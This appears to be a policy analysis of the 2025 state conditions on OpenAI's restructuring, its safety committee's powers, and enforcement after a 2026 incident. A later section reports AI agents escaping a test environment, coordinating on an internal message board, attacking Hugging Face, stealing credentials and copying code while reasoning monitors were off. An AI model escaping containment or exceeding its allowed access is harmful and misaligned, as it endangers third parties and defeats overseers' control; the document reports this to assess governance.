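Four of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs contain most of the safety terms. Paragraph 8 requires that, on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's board consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule covers decisions by members of the Safety and Security Committee.

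Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests, so this rule is a substantial change. It is also fairly secure, because it is in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend that part.

The rule does not cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by four critics of the original plan, gives lobbying as an example. The mission is also broad enough to support opposite conclusions about the same model. A director who wants an early release can argue that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. Paragraph 8 excludes profit as a reason, but this argument is based on the mission, and it would be hard to prove that the director did not believe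 it.

Paragraph 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit. It also requires the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The details depend on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. The memorandum quotes one line of it, about overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment". Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to publish the rest.

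The public therefore knows that the committee must approve some of the company's actions, but not exactly which ones. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator and one of the four critics, said that month on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI* that the committee can arguably decide for itself what counts as a safety issue. If so, the vague wording helps a determined committee, but a timid one could use it as an excuse to leave difficult questions to the company.

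Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and not on OpenAI Group's. The chair may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees as an observer, and must receive the information that board's directors regularly get, along with anything else the board sees about AI safety. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair.

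These rules apply only to the chair. When OpenAI restructured, the committee had three other members: Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony. All three sat on both boards, so most of the committee owed duties to the company as well as the charity, though paragraph 8 requires them to put the mission first.

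Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can order safeguards, and can even stop a release outright, when a model falls within "the applicable risk thresholds". OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework.

Suppose the framework allows OpenAI to release any model that scores below a set limit on tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A new model scores just below the limit, but the committee suspects that the tests missed something. Paragraph 11 lets the committee hold the model back without showing that it reached the limit. Without that paragraph, OpenAI's managers could object that the model had passed the tests.

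The paragraph mentions releases but not training or internal testing. Paragraph 9 covers development, so the committee can probably halt these too. Clearer wording would have been useful, because the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI's experimental models attacked another company's systems during testing in July 2026.

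### Directors, reports and meetings

Five other paragraphs are meant to keep the Foundation somewhat independent and the attorney general informed.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Within a year, a second Foundation director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board | All the other directors can sit on both boards |
| 17 | A public report at least once a year on the company's progress towards its mission | It need not cover the committee's decisions |
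| 18 | Meetings with the attorney general: senior company staff every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year | The Safety and Security Committee need not take part |
| 19 | At least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to certain changes | The attorney general gets notice but no veto |
| 20 | Payment for experts who help the attorney general review those changes | The experts' work on anything else is not included |

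Paragraph 19 covers four kinds of change: a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, an amendment to its charter that weakens the Foundation's special shares, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all material facts, and the 21-day period does not start until it does. In a large deal, a company that leaves one out may have to delay the closing.

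Under paragraph 20, OpenAI has to pay if Bonta hires a bank to examine a merger, but not if he hires scientists to examine a model. If the state is worried about a dangerous release, it must find its own experts or rely on what OpenAI tells it. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states is stronger on this point because Meta has to pay for its auditor's whole review.

The Foundation has better access. Under paragraph 13, OpenAI Group must give it the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this provision to have company engineers rerun a safety test. But the memorandum does not require the committee to have its own staff, and in November 2025 the committee consisted of four part-time directors. Whitmer said that having them do the job alone would be a "big failure mode".

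Paragraph 14 changes little on its own. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not sit on the company's board, the minimum the paragraph requires. Whitmer would have preferred about two directors on both boards and the rest independent.

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement, but the company's own board decides who meets this test. Obsolete cited research by two watchdog groups that found possible conflicts of interest for three directors OpenAI counted as independent. The three ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or could profit from its growth. One of them was D'Angelo, a member of the Safety and Security Committee. Such ties do not always make a director compliant, since D'Angelo had voted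 to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

### How Delaware's terms differ

Delaware's terms closely follow California's. Not For Private Gain matches the two documents paragraph by paragraph, and for the main safety terms, Delaware's paragraph numbers are two lower than California's. For example, Delaware's paragraph 6 contains the mission-only rule in almost the same words as California's paragraph 8.

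The two states treat the OpenAI Charter differently. In this 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised, among other things, to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. California's paragraph 4 requires OpenAI Group only to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company "will use". Delaware's announcement lists the company's use of those principles as a commitment. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions.

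Delaware's wording is stronger, but probably not strong enough to make OpenAI help a competitor. The promise depends on a rival's values and how close the rival is to AGI, and OpenAI would judge both. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

California also obtained terms that have little to do with safety, such as OpenAI's agreement in paragraph 1 to keep its headquarters in the state. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Obsolete contrasts this with a Wall Street Journal report that executives had discussed leaving if the restructuring failed.

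### What California could do about a breach

Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides accept its jurisdiction. This could save California a long preliminary fight. Courts usually apply the law of a corporation's home state to its internal affairs, and OpenAI (2025) noted in its reply to a petition to Bonta that the petition had raised the question of whether California or Delaware law applied. Under paragraph 5, the Foundation's directors still owe their duties under Delaware law, so a judge in San Francisco might have to decide what that law requires.

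The memorandum's terms probably impose lasting duties, even though it calls them "Representations". OpenAI could argue that the label makes them only statements about the new structure at closing in October 2025. But they appear under the words "It is therefore agreed", and promises of yearly reports and quarterly meetings make sense only if they continue after closing.

OpenAI would have a better argument about who is bound. The memorandum names only the attorney general and the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., as parties, but many of the duties fall on OpenAI Group. If OpenAI Group failed to publish its yearly report, Bonta could sue the nonprofit for not making it do so, but he might have to persuade the judge that the court could also order the company to publish it. There would be no such doubt if OpenAI Group had also signed the memorandum as a party.

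The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Damages for breach of contract usually depend on a loss, and the loss from a missed meeting or an ignored safety committee is hard to measure in money. Bonta would more likely ask the judge to order OpenAI to comply, and OpenAI would risk contempt if it disobeyed.

How well enforcement works depends on the kind of breach. If the committee tells OpenAI Group to hold back a model and the company releases it anyway, the violation is clear, and the attorney general could ask for an emergency order to take the model offline. But if the committee approves the model because its members fear upsetting investors, OpenAI would have followed every step in the memorandum. The attorney general would have to prove that the directors ignored the mission, probably without a written record of their reasons, since the memorandum does not require one. Not For Private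 Gain proposed that the attorneys general demand such records for important safety decisions, which would make paragraph 8 enforceable with little extra work.

The memorandum also does not provide for a monitor or assessor, so the state depends on OpenAI's own information, meetings with the company and whistleblowers to detect a breach. This is worrying because Facebook broke its 2012 order for years even with an assessor. However, Bonta's office can contact senior managers directly, and paragraph 18 requires OpenAI to give it "timely information" about its operations. Whitmer regards the scheduled meetings as a minimum and thinks OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more.

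Paragraph 28 preserves all of the attorney general's other powers, which may matter more than the memorandum when the state wants money. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, his office sought civil penalties under California's unfair competition law.

### What Delaware could do

Whitmer believes that either attorney general could sue OpenAI for breaking the terms. Delaware's case is less certain, because the Statement of No Objection is not an agreement. Jennings could argue that she withheld her objection only on conditions, and that she may object if OpenAI breaks them. By then, however, the restructuring would be complete and investors would have bought shares in the new company. A court might enforce a broken condition, but it would be very reluctant to undo the whole deal.

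Jennings's stronger option is to sue the Foundation's directors if they neglect their legal duty to the charity's mission. She can do this without relying on the Statement. In principle, this option covers a committee that approves a dangerous model for commercial reasons, or a board that keeps company directors who undermine the mission.

Such a case would be hard to win before anything had gone wrong. Courts usually defer to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith, and a judge would hear conflicting expert evidence about the model's risks. Delaware's courts have a lot of experience with directors' duties but much less with AI. The attorney general can also demand information before deciding whether to sue. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Jennings's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in 2026.

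OpenAI Group's shareholders could also sue the directors on the company's behalf for putting profit first on safety issues, because the certificate of incorporation makes the mission the only consideration on those issues. Whitmer knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission this way.

While OpenAI Group is private, shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2 percent of it, a stake worth about $10 billion at the company's late 2025 valuation of about $500 billion. Few investors with so much at stake would sue to make the company more cautious. If the company goes public, the threshold falls to 2 percent or $2 million, whichever is lower, which a small group of concerned shareholders could meet.

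### How OpenAI could weaken the terms without a clear breach

The memorandum has no expiry date, and paragraph 27 requires written consent from both sides to end it. Because nothing more is required, a future attorney general could release OpenAI, with the company's consent, without inviting public comments or persuading a judge. By comparison, the FTC invited public comments on X's petition, and the government failed to persuade a judge in TikTok's case.

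OpenAI could also end the Foundation's control while leaving the memorandum in place. That control depends on the Foundation's Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Under paragraph 2, it lasts only "so long as" the Foundation holds the shares, and the Foundation's own board decides whether to give them up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control, so California would get 21 days' notice. The state could then argue in court that the Foundation's directors were betraying the charity, but it could not refuse permission itself.

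The committee's approval right comes from a contract, so it might survive the loss of the shares. But the Foundation and OpenAI Group are the only parties to that contract, and their boards have almost all the same members. Paragraph 9 requires them to send California any material amendment "promptly", which could mean after they have signed it.

The notice rule in paragraph 11 is slightly better. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the paragraph sets no minimum notice period and does not require approval. Under the same paragraph, the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so abolishing that power would break the memorandum. Smaller changes are harder to challenge. For example, the Foundation could require a unanimous vote to halt a release or give the committee only two days to decide. The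 committee would keep its formal power but use it less often.

The attorneys general could have required 21 days' notice of such changes, with experts at OpenAI's expense, as paragraph 19 does for other changes. Requiring their own consent would have been better still. OpenAI might have resisted giving politicians a veto over its internal rules, but Facebook accepted outside limits on its governance in 2019, including protection for the members of its privacy committee.

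Other shareholders have a limited way to put pressure on OpenAI Group's directors. They can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, the others hold 74 percent and need 66.7:

66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 90%

Holders of nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support the removal, which is very unlikely at present. Removal becomes easier as the Foundation's stake shrinks. If the stake fell to 15 percent, removal would require the support of about 78 percent of the other shares. The Foundation may well sell shares to pay for the $25 billion it has promised for health research and for making society more resilient to AI.

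### Whether the attorneys general settled for too little

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had urged the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to a fully independent nonprofit. The coalition's model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the shared directors created "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

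An independent foundation would have no such conflicts, but it would have no power over the company. Blue Cross's money could do good wherever it was spent, but OpenAI's charity exists to make sure that a particular technology is safe, and a foundation with $130 billion and no veto could not stop the company from releasing a model. The coalition's remedy is better for protecting charitable money, while the attorneys general's is better for controlling the models if someone uses the veto.

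Not For Private Gain is more favourable. It considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission but "a substantial improvement" on the 2024 plan. It most regrets that the nonprofit gave up its exclusive right to govern AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Now OpenAI Group can sell AGI like any other product, subject to the committee's approval on safety, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032.

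The group also points out that the Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This gives the charity a financial reason to want fast growth, even though it is supposed to slow the company down when necessary.

Jennings defended the terms as the result of "a long and intensive negotiation" that put safety first. California Attorney General Bonta said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had secured concessions on safety and on the proper use of charitable assets. He told Fortune (2025) that his office would therefore "not be in court opposing" the plan. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, was suing to stop the restructuring. His lawyer called the agreement "hastily arranged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI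 Restructuring* (2025), but that description is hard to accept after a year of talks.

A more serious objection, from Obsolete, is that the law allowed the restructuring only if it would advance the mission better than the existing structure, and that the attorneys general could have blocked it but chose not to. The old structure was stronger on paper, because the nonprofit could direct every part of the business.

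The nonprofit's control of OpenAI had not worked well in practice. After some of its directors tried to remove Altman in 2023, they lost influence or left, and he stayed. If the states had won in court, they might have preserved complete control that nobody used. By settling, they got a narrower power in writing and a commitment from OpenAI to keep talking to them. That was a reasonable trade for safety, though it does not show that the Foundation received enough money for giving up the profit caps. The terms are much harder to defend where a stronger version would have burdened OpenAI little, such as a written record of the committee's decisions or a fixed notice period for changes to its powers.

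### A veto with no fixed standard

The conditions let the committee stop a release but set no standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. The memorandum refers to "applicable risk thresholds" but does not define them, and it does not require OpenAI to keep its Preparedness Framework or tell the attorney general before changing it. OpenAI could double the level of risk it is willing to accept without breaching paragraph 11. The committee could still block a model that fell within the new threshold, but it would have to be stricter than the company's own policy each time.

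The housing decree, by contrast, set fixed limits that could be applied without judging anyone's reasons. Fixed limits were possible because both sides could measure the harm. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of whether an AI model could help cause a disaster, and a threshold written in October 2025 might have become useless within a year. A committee can respond to risks the drafters did not foresee, so there is a good case for relying on its judgement.

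The attorneys general could have protected the framework without writing it themselves by requiring the committee to approve any change that loosens a threshold and to publish its reasons. California's SB 53 does not provide this protection, because it lets a developer change its framework without anyone else's agreement. The committee may already have the power to approve such changes under the 2024 resolution, but the memorandum does not state this.

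## OpenAI's first year under the conditions

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed models before release, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that in many other cases the committee's questions had delayed a model before the final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript in a review of OpenAI's compliance.

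This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, when or why. The committee has had its authority since September 2024, so both delays could have happened before the attorneys general set their conditions. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee asked for delays only when they did the company little harm.

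### A new director and a missing report

By late October 2026, OpenAI needed a second Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, only to the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that this met the requirement but suggests it was a public-relations move, since OpenAI was facing an uproar over its safety record.

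Christiano may not strictly satisfy paragraph 14, which says that "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this required someone who was already a director in October 2025 to leave the company's board, and Christiano joined later. A judge would probably not object, because the Foundation now has the second separate director that the clause was meant to provide. But having an existing director leave the company's board would have reduced the overlap between the boards by one person. In July, OpenAI instead increased the overlap by appointing two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

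OpenAI Group also has to publish a report "at least annually" on its progress towards the mission. It appears not to have published one by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The most natural reading of the condition is that the first report was due by 28 October, which would make this the clearest breach of the conditions so far and the easiest to put right. OpenAI could argue that "annually" means once in each calendar year, which would give it until the end of December, and the memorandum sets no date that would rule this out.

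Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain how OpenAI decides what counts as a safety issue, when the committee has used its powers, and how the committee learns of incidents. Paragraph 17 requires none of this, and OpenAI could satisfy it with a brochure about medical research that showed progress towards the mission.

### A committee without staff

The committee appears to have no staff of its own. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain found that these hires support the Foundation's grants and general operations. For example, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the Foundation's programme on AI resilience. By September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

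Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in *Musk v. Altman* whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization", and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so the answer may sound worse than it was. Still, a committee of part-time directors with no staff has to rely on the people it oversees for its facts.

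*OpenAI Report Card* asserts that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but the text does not require this. The company would break paragraph 13 only if the Foundation asked for help and did not get it, and nobody has reported such a refusal. The Foundation's directors could ask for engineers at any time, so if the committee lacks staff, they probably bear most of the blame.

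### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and announced this on 21 July.

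OpenAI has not made public what the committee knew beforehand. The timeline in Not For Private Gain's review, which relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, suggests there was a good deal to know. The agents had been exchanging messages on an internal message board since 12 May, the day Kolter testified. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but did not grasp what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The software OpenAI uses to monitor its models' reasoning was not running on the tests.

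OpenAI could have left Kolter unaware of all this without breaching the conditions. Paragraph 10 entitles him, as the committee's chair, to the safety information that the board receives. It did not require anyone to send him warnings that managers had not taken to the board. The attorneys general could have required OpenAI to tell the committee directly whenever a model escaped from a test. Facebook's 2020 order contains a similar duty to report misuse of users' data within 30 days.

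OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. That role is appropriate, but the investigation should also examine whether the committee itself was curious enough. In August the company slowed some of its training, partly because Astra, a model it had not yet released, seemed close to a critical level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain does not credit the committee with either decision in its account.

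### California goes to court

State officials were already investigating OpenAI when the attack happened. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported in June that 42 attorneys general were examining user safety, data practices and child protection. The company had just filed confidentially to go public.

The two states that had set the conditions opened separate inquiries in response to the attack. California announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Baker reported that Delaware's attorney general also served one. On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for documents on their safety incidents and safeguards.

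On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. The complaint makes two kinds of claim. One is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but according to the complaint, it failed to follow its own policies, removed protections from the models it was testing, and ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped.

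The law of deception applies to an AI developer's safety promises. No order required OpenAI to monitor its tests, but the company said it monitored them, and the state can sue if that statement was misleading. OpenAI's best defence may be that few people chose ChatGPT because of what the company said about its test environments. That defence would be stronger against a claim for customer refunds than against a request that the company stop making the statements.

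The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares, traditionally applied to hazards such as pollution. It does not depend on a false statement. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who uses an internet-connected computer, and it mentions power grids and hospital systems (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). One attack on one company would be a weak basis for this theory, so the number of incidents matters. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported.

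The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. As in the FTC's cases, the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the maximum would be small:

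80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If each Californian who received a misleading statement counted as a separate violation, the penalties for a million people would reach $5 billion, the amount Facebook paid in 2019.

A penalty on the Foundation would take money that is meant for the charitable mission and that Bonta's office is responsible for protecting. The state would do better to seek penalties mainly from OpenAI Group and ask the court to order the Foundation to supervise the company properly.

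The order could easily matter more than the money, because if a judge required OpenAI to monitor every test of a dangerous model, the company would risk contempt if it later failed to. The two sides could also agree to such terms in a settlement and have an outside firm check compliance.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that all the big AI developers had run into the same problem, but the state seemed to be targeting only one of them. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also says it is building more isolated test environments and restricting their internet access.

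The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some merit, because models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems. Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI businesses over such incidents (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and others). But a company cannot defend a misleading statement by showing that its competitors have the same problem. Not For Private Gain also calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

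### Why the state did not sue under the memorandum

The first page of California's complaint cites two statutes, one on unfair competition and one on nuisance. Bonta chose laws that would apply to OpenAI even if the company had never signed anything. The page does not cite the charities law behind the 2025 memorandum or list a claim for breach of contract, and the opening paragraphs, which summarise the state's case, do not mention the memorandum. The state could still use the memorandum as evidence, for example to show that OpenAI knew officials were relying on its safety processes.

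Few of the memorandum's terms fit what went wrong. Paragraph 11 lets the committee halt a model's release, but OpenAI had not released these models, and there is no sign that it defied the committee. Paragraph 8 requires directors to put the mission first on safety issues. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's culture favoured growth over safety, which is the kind of problem paragraph 8 was meant to prevent. However, the paragraph covers the board and the committee, and employees made many of the decisions that led to the attack. The state would have to show that directors took part in those decisions or deliberately left them to others, and that their reasons had nothing to do with the mission.

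Paragraph 12, under which OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", comes closer. It expressly covers the development of AI as well as its deployment, but it sets no standard for the measures. OpenAI had some safeguards in place in July, and it could argue that even inadequate measures meet the requirement.

The state's best argument under the memorandum might concern OpenAI's promise in paragraph 18 to provide timely information. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered the state's subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of stonewalling.

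If the allegation is accurate, it weakens one of the better arguments for the 2025 deal, that OpenAI would find it hard to refuse requests from Bonta's office. OpenAI disputes the broader account and says it has engaged constructively with the office. Either way, the office resorted to subpoenas, which it could have issued without a memorandum.

Even a clear breach of paragraph 18 would be of little use in court, because the memorandum sets no penalty and only the nonprofit signed it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can sue both the nonprofit and the company and seek money for each violation, so a lawyer who could bring either claim would naturally lead with this one.

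The choice suggests that the memorandum is of little use against bad decisions by a company's staff that no specific term forbids. It does not prove that a claim under the memorandum would fail, and Bonta may be keeping one in reserve. The memorandum was designed to protect the committee's authority and keep officials informed, so it is more useful before an accident than after one.

California kept its right to bring other claims when it signed the memorandum, though. Under paragraph 23, the terms do not determine either side's rights in any other litigation "concerning any subject". OpenAI therefore cannot tell the judge that it settled Bonta's current claims a year earlier. In 2019, by contrast, the FTC gave up claims against Facebook that it had not yet discovered.

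### Broken terms and disappointed hopes

The two main reviews of OpenAI's first year both come from critics, and both are harsher about its conduct than about its compliance. Not For Private Gain examined 20 commitments in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment and the October deadlines. It rated five as met, eight as "presumed" met, one as partly met, one as uncertain, and two as too early to judge. It called the remaining three "potentially noncompliant" but found no definite breach.

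The eight presumptions cover matters that Not For Private Gain could not confirm, such as whether the contract giving the committee its approval right remains in place and whether the directors who sit on both boards have had their yearly training. OpenAI may well have met all of these conditions, but outsiders cannot tell, and the memorandum mostly does not require OpenAI to show them that it has.

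*OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, concludes that the company "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". That is a fair summary of the board appointments. Some of the report card's other criticisms are about things the conditions do not cover, as the table shows.

| Criticism | What the memorandum requires | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement | The nonprofit keeps the mission in its certificate of incorporation | Only if the certificate changed |
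| It dissolved four safety teams | Nothing about particular teams | No |
| Directors have business ties to the company | A majority of OpenAI Group's directors are independent, in its own board's judgement | Hard to prove |
| ChatGPT's protections for teenagers are inadequate | OpenAI continues to take measures against risks to teenagers | Probably not, since it has taken several |
| The boards still overlap almost completely | Two Foundation directors sit only on its board | No |

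The *Report Card*'s heading says that OpenAI has dismantled its safety teams since the restructuring, but the report's own details spread the closures over about two years, so some probably came before it. The most important closure here is that of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

The business ties are more serious. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo held shares, according to the *Report Card*. D'Angelo was on the Safety and Security Committee at the time of the restructuring. A committee member with a personal stake in a large supplier has something to gain from OpenAI's growth. This does not show that D'Angelo would approve a dangerous model, and the contract may have been a good one for OpenAI.

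In a letter announced by the Economic Security Project, a coalition of California nonprofits asked Bonta to examine these conflicts and called for an independent valuation of the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit before the company sells shares to the public. The request is reasonable, and Bonta can agree to it without first finding a breach.

Meanwhile, the part of OpenAI's safety policy that is legally binding has become narrower than the policy itself. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with California's SB 53. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in effect but does not serve this purpose. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that some of the stronger promises appear only in the older one:

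- OpenAI will stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical level of capability.
- Outside experts will test models and safeguards. The new framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek their input.
- The rules cover models that OpenAI uses internally. The new framework is mostly about models it releases.

The last difference is particularly awkward after July, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still inside the company. OpenAI has since said it will update the Preparedness Framework in response.

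### Assessors that OpenAI chose

On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work with OpenAI on site, within a scope they agree with the company. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees.

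In some ways this is better than the assessments the FTC got from PwC under Facebook's 2012 order. OpenAI's four assessors specialise in the technology they are examining, and one may notice what another has missed. They also started within four months of the incident, whereas Facebook's stricter rules for assessors took effect two years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal became public.

METR has already shown some independence. In August, it and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident on the same day that OpenAI published its own technical report.

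The arrangement's weakness is that OpenAI can change it. OpenAI describes its use of assessors as a pilot and can end it without a regulator's agreement. Under the 2020 order, by contrast, Facebook's managers cannot replace an assessor on their own. An assessor that wants OpenAI to invite it back also has a reason to soften its criticism, though doing so could damage its reputation for candour.

Another risk is that the agreed scope may exclude evidence an assessor turns out to need. An assessor testing OpenAI's monitoring software might suspect that managers are ignoring the alerts, but OpenAI can refuse to provide emails and interviews that fall outside the agreement. The government can seek penalties under the 2020 order if Facebook hides a material fact from its assessor, whereas if OpenAI withheld one from METR, the state would probably have to show that the company had also misled the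 public.

OpenAI also decides what to do with the results, whereas Meta's 2026 settlement with the states sets deadlines for acting on any gap the auditor finds. OpenAI's assessors can recommend a change and publish the recommendation, but the company may reject it. Publicity puts pressure on a company that wants to sell shares, and that may often be enough. The pressure will be weakest when fixing the problem would delay an important model.

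California could keep most of this arrangement's advantages and remove its main weakness by settling the lawsuit. The settlement could require OpenAI to keep outside assessors for a fixed period, give them any information relevant to a loss of control, and get the state's consent before removing one. It could also require that their unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, giving its four or five part-time directors a better source than the company's own briefings. OpenAI would find it hard to call these terms unreasonable. After the attack, it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommending that SB 53 require independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.
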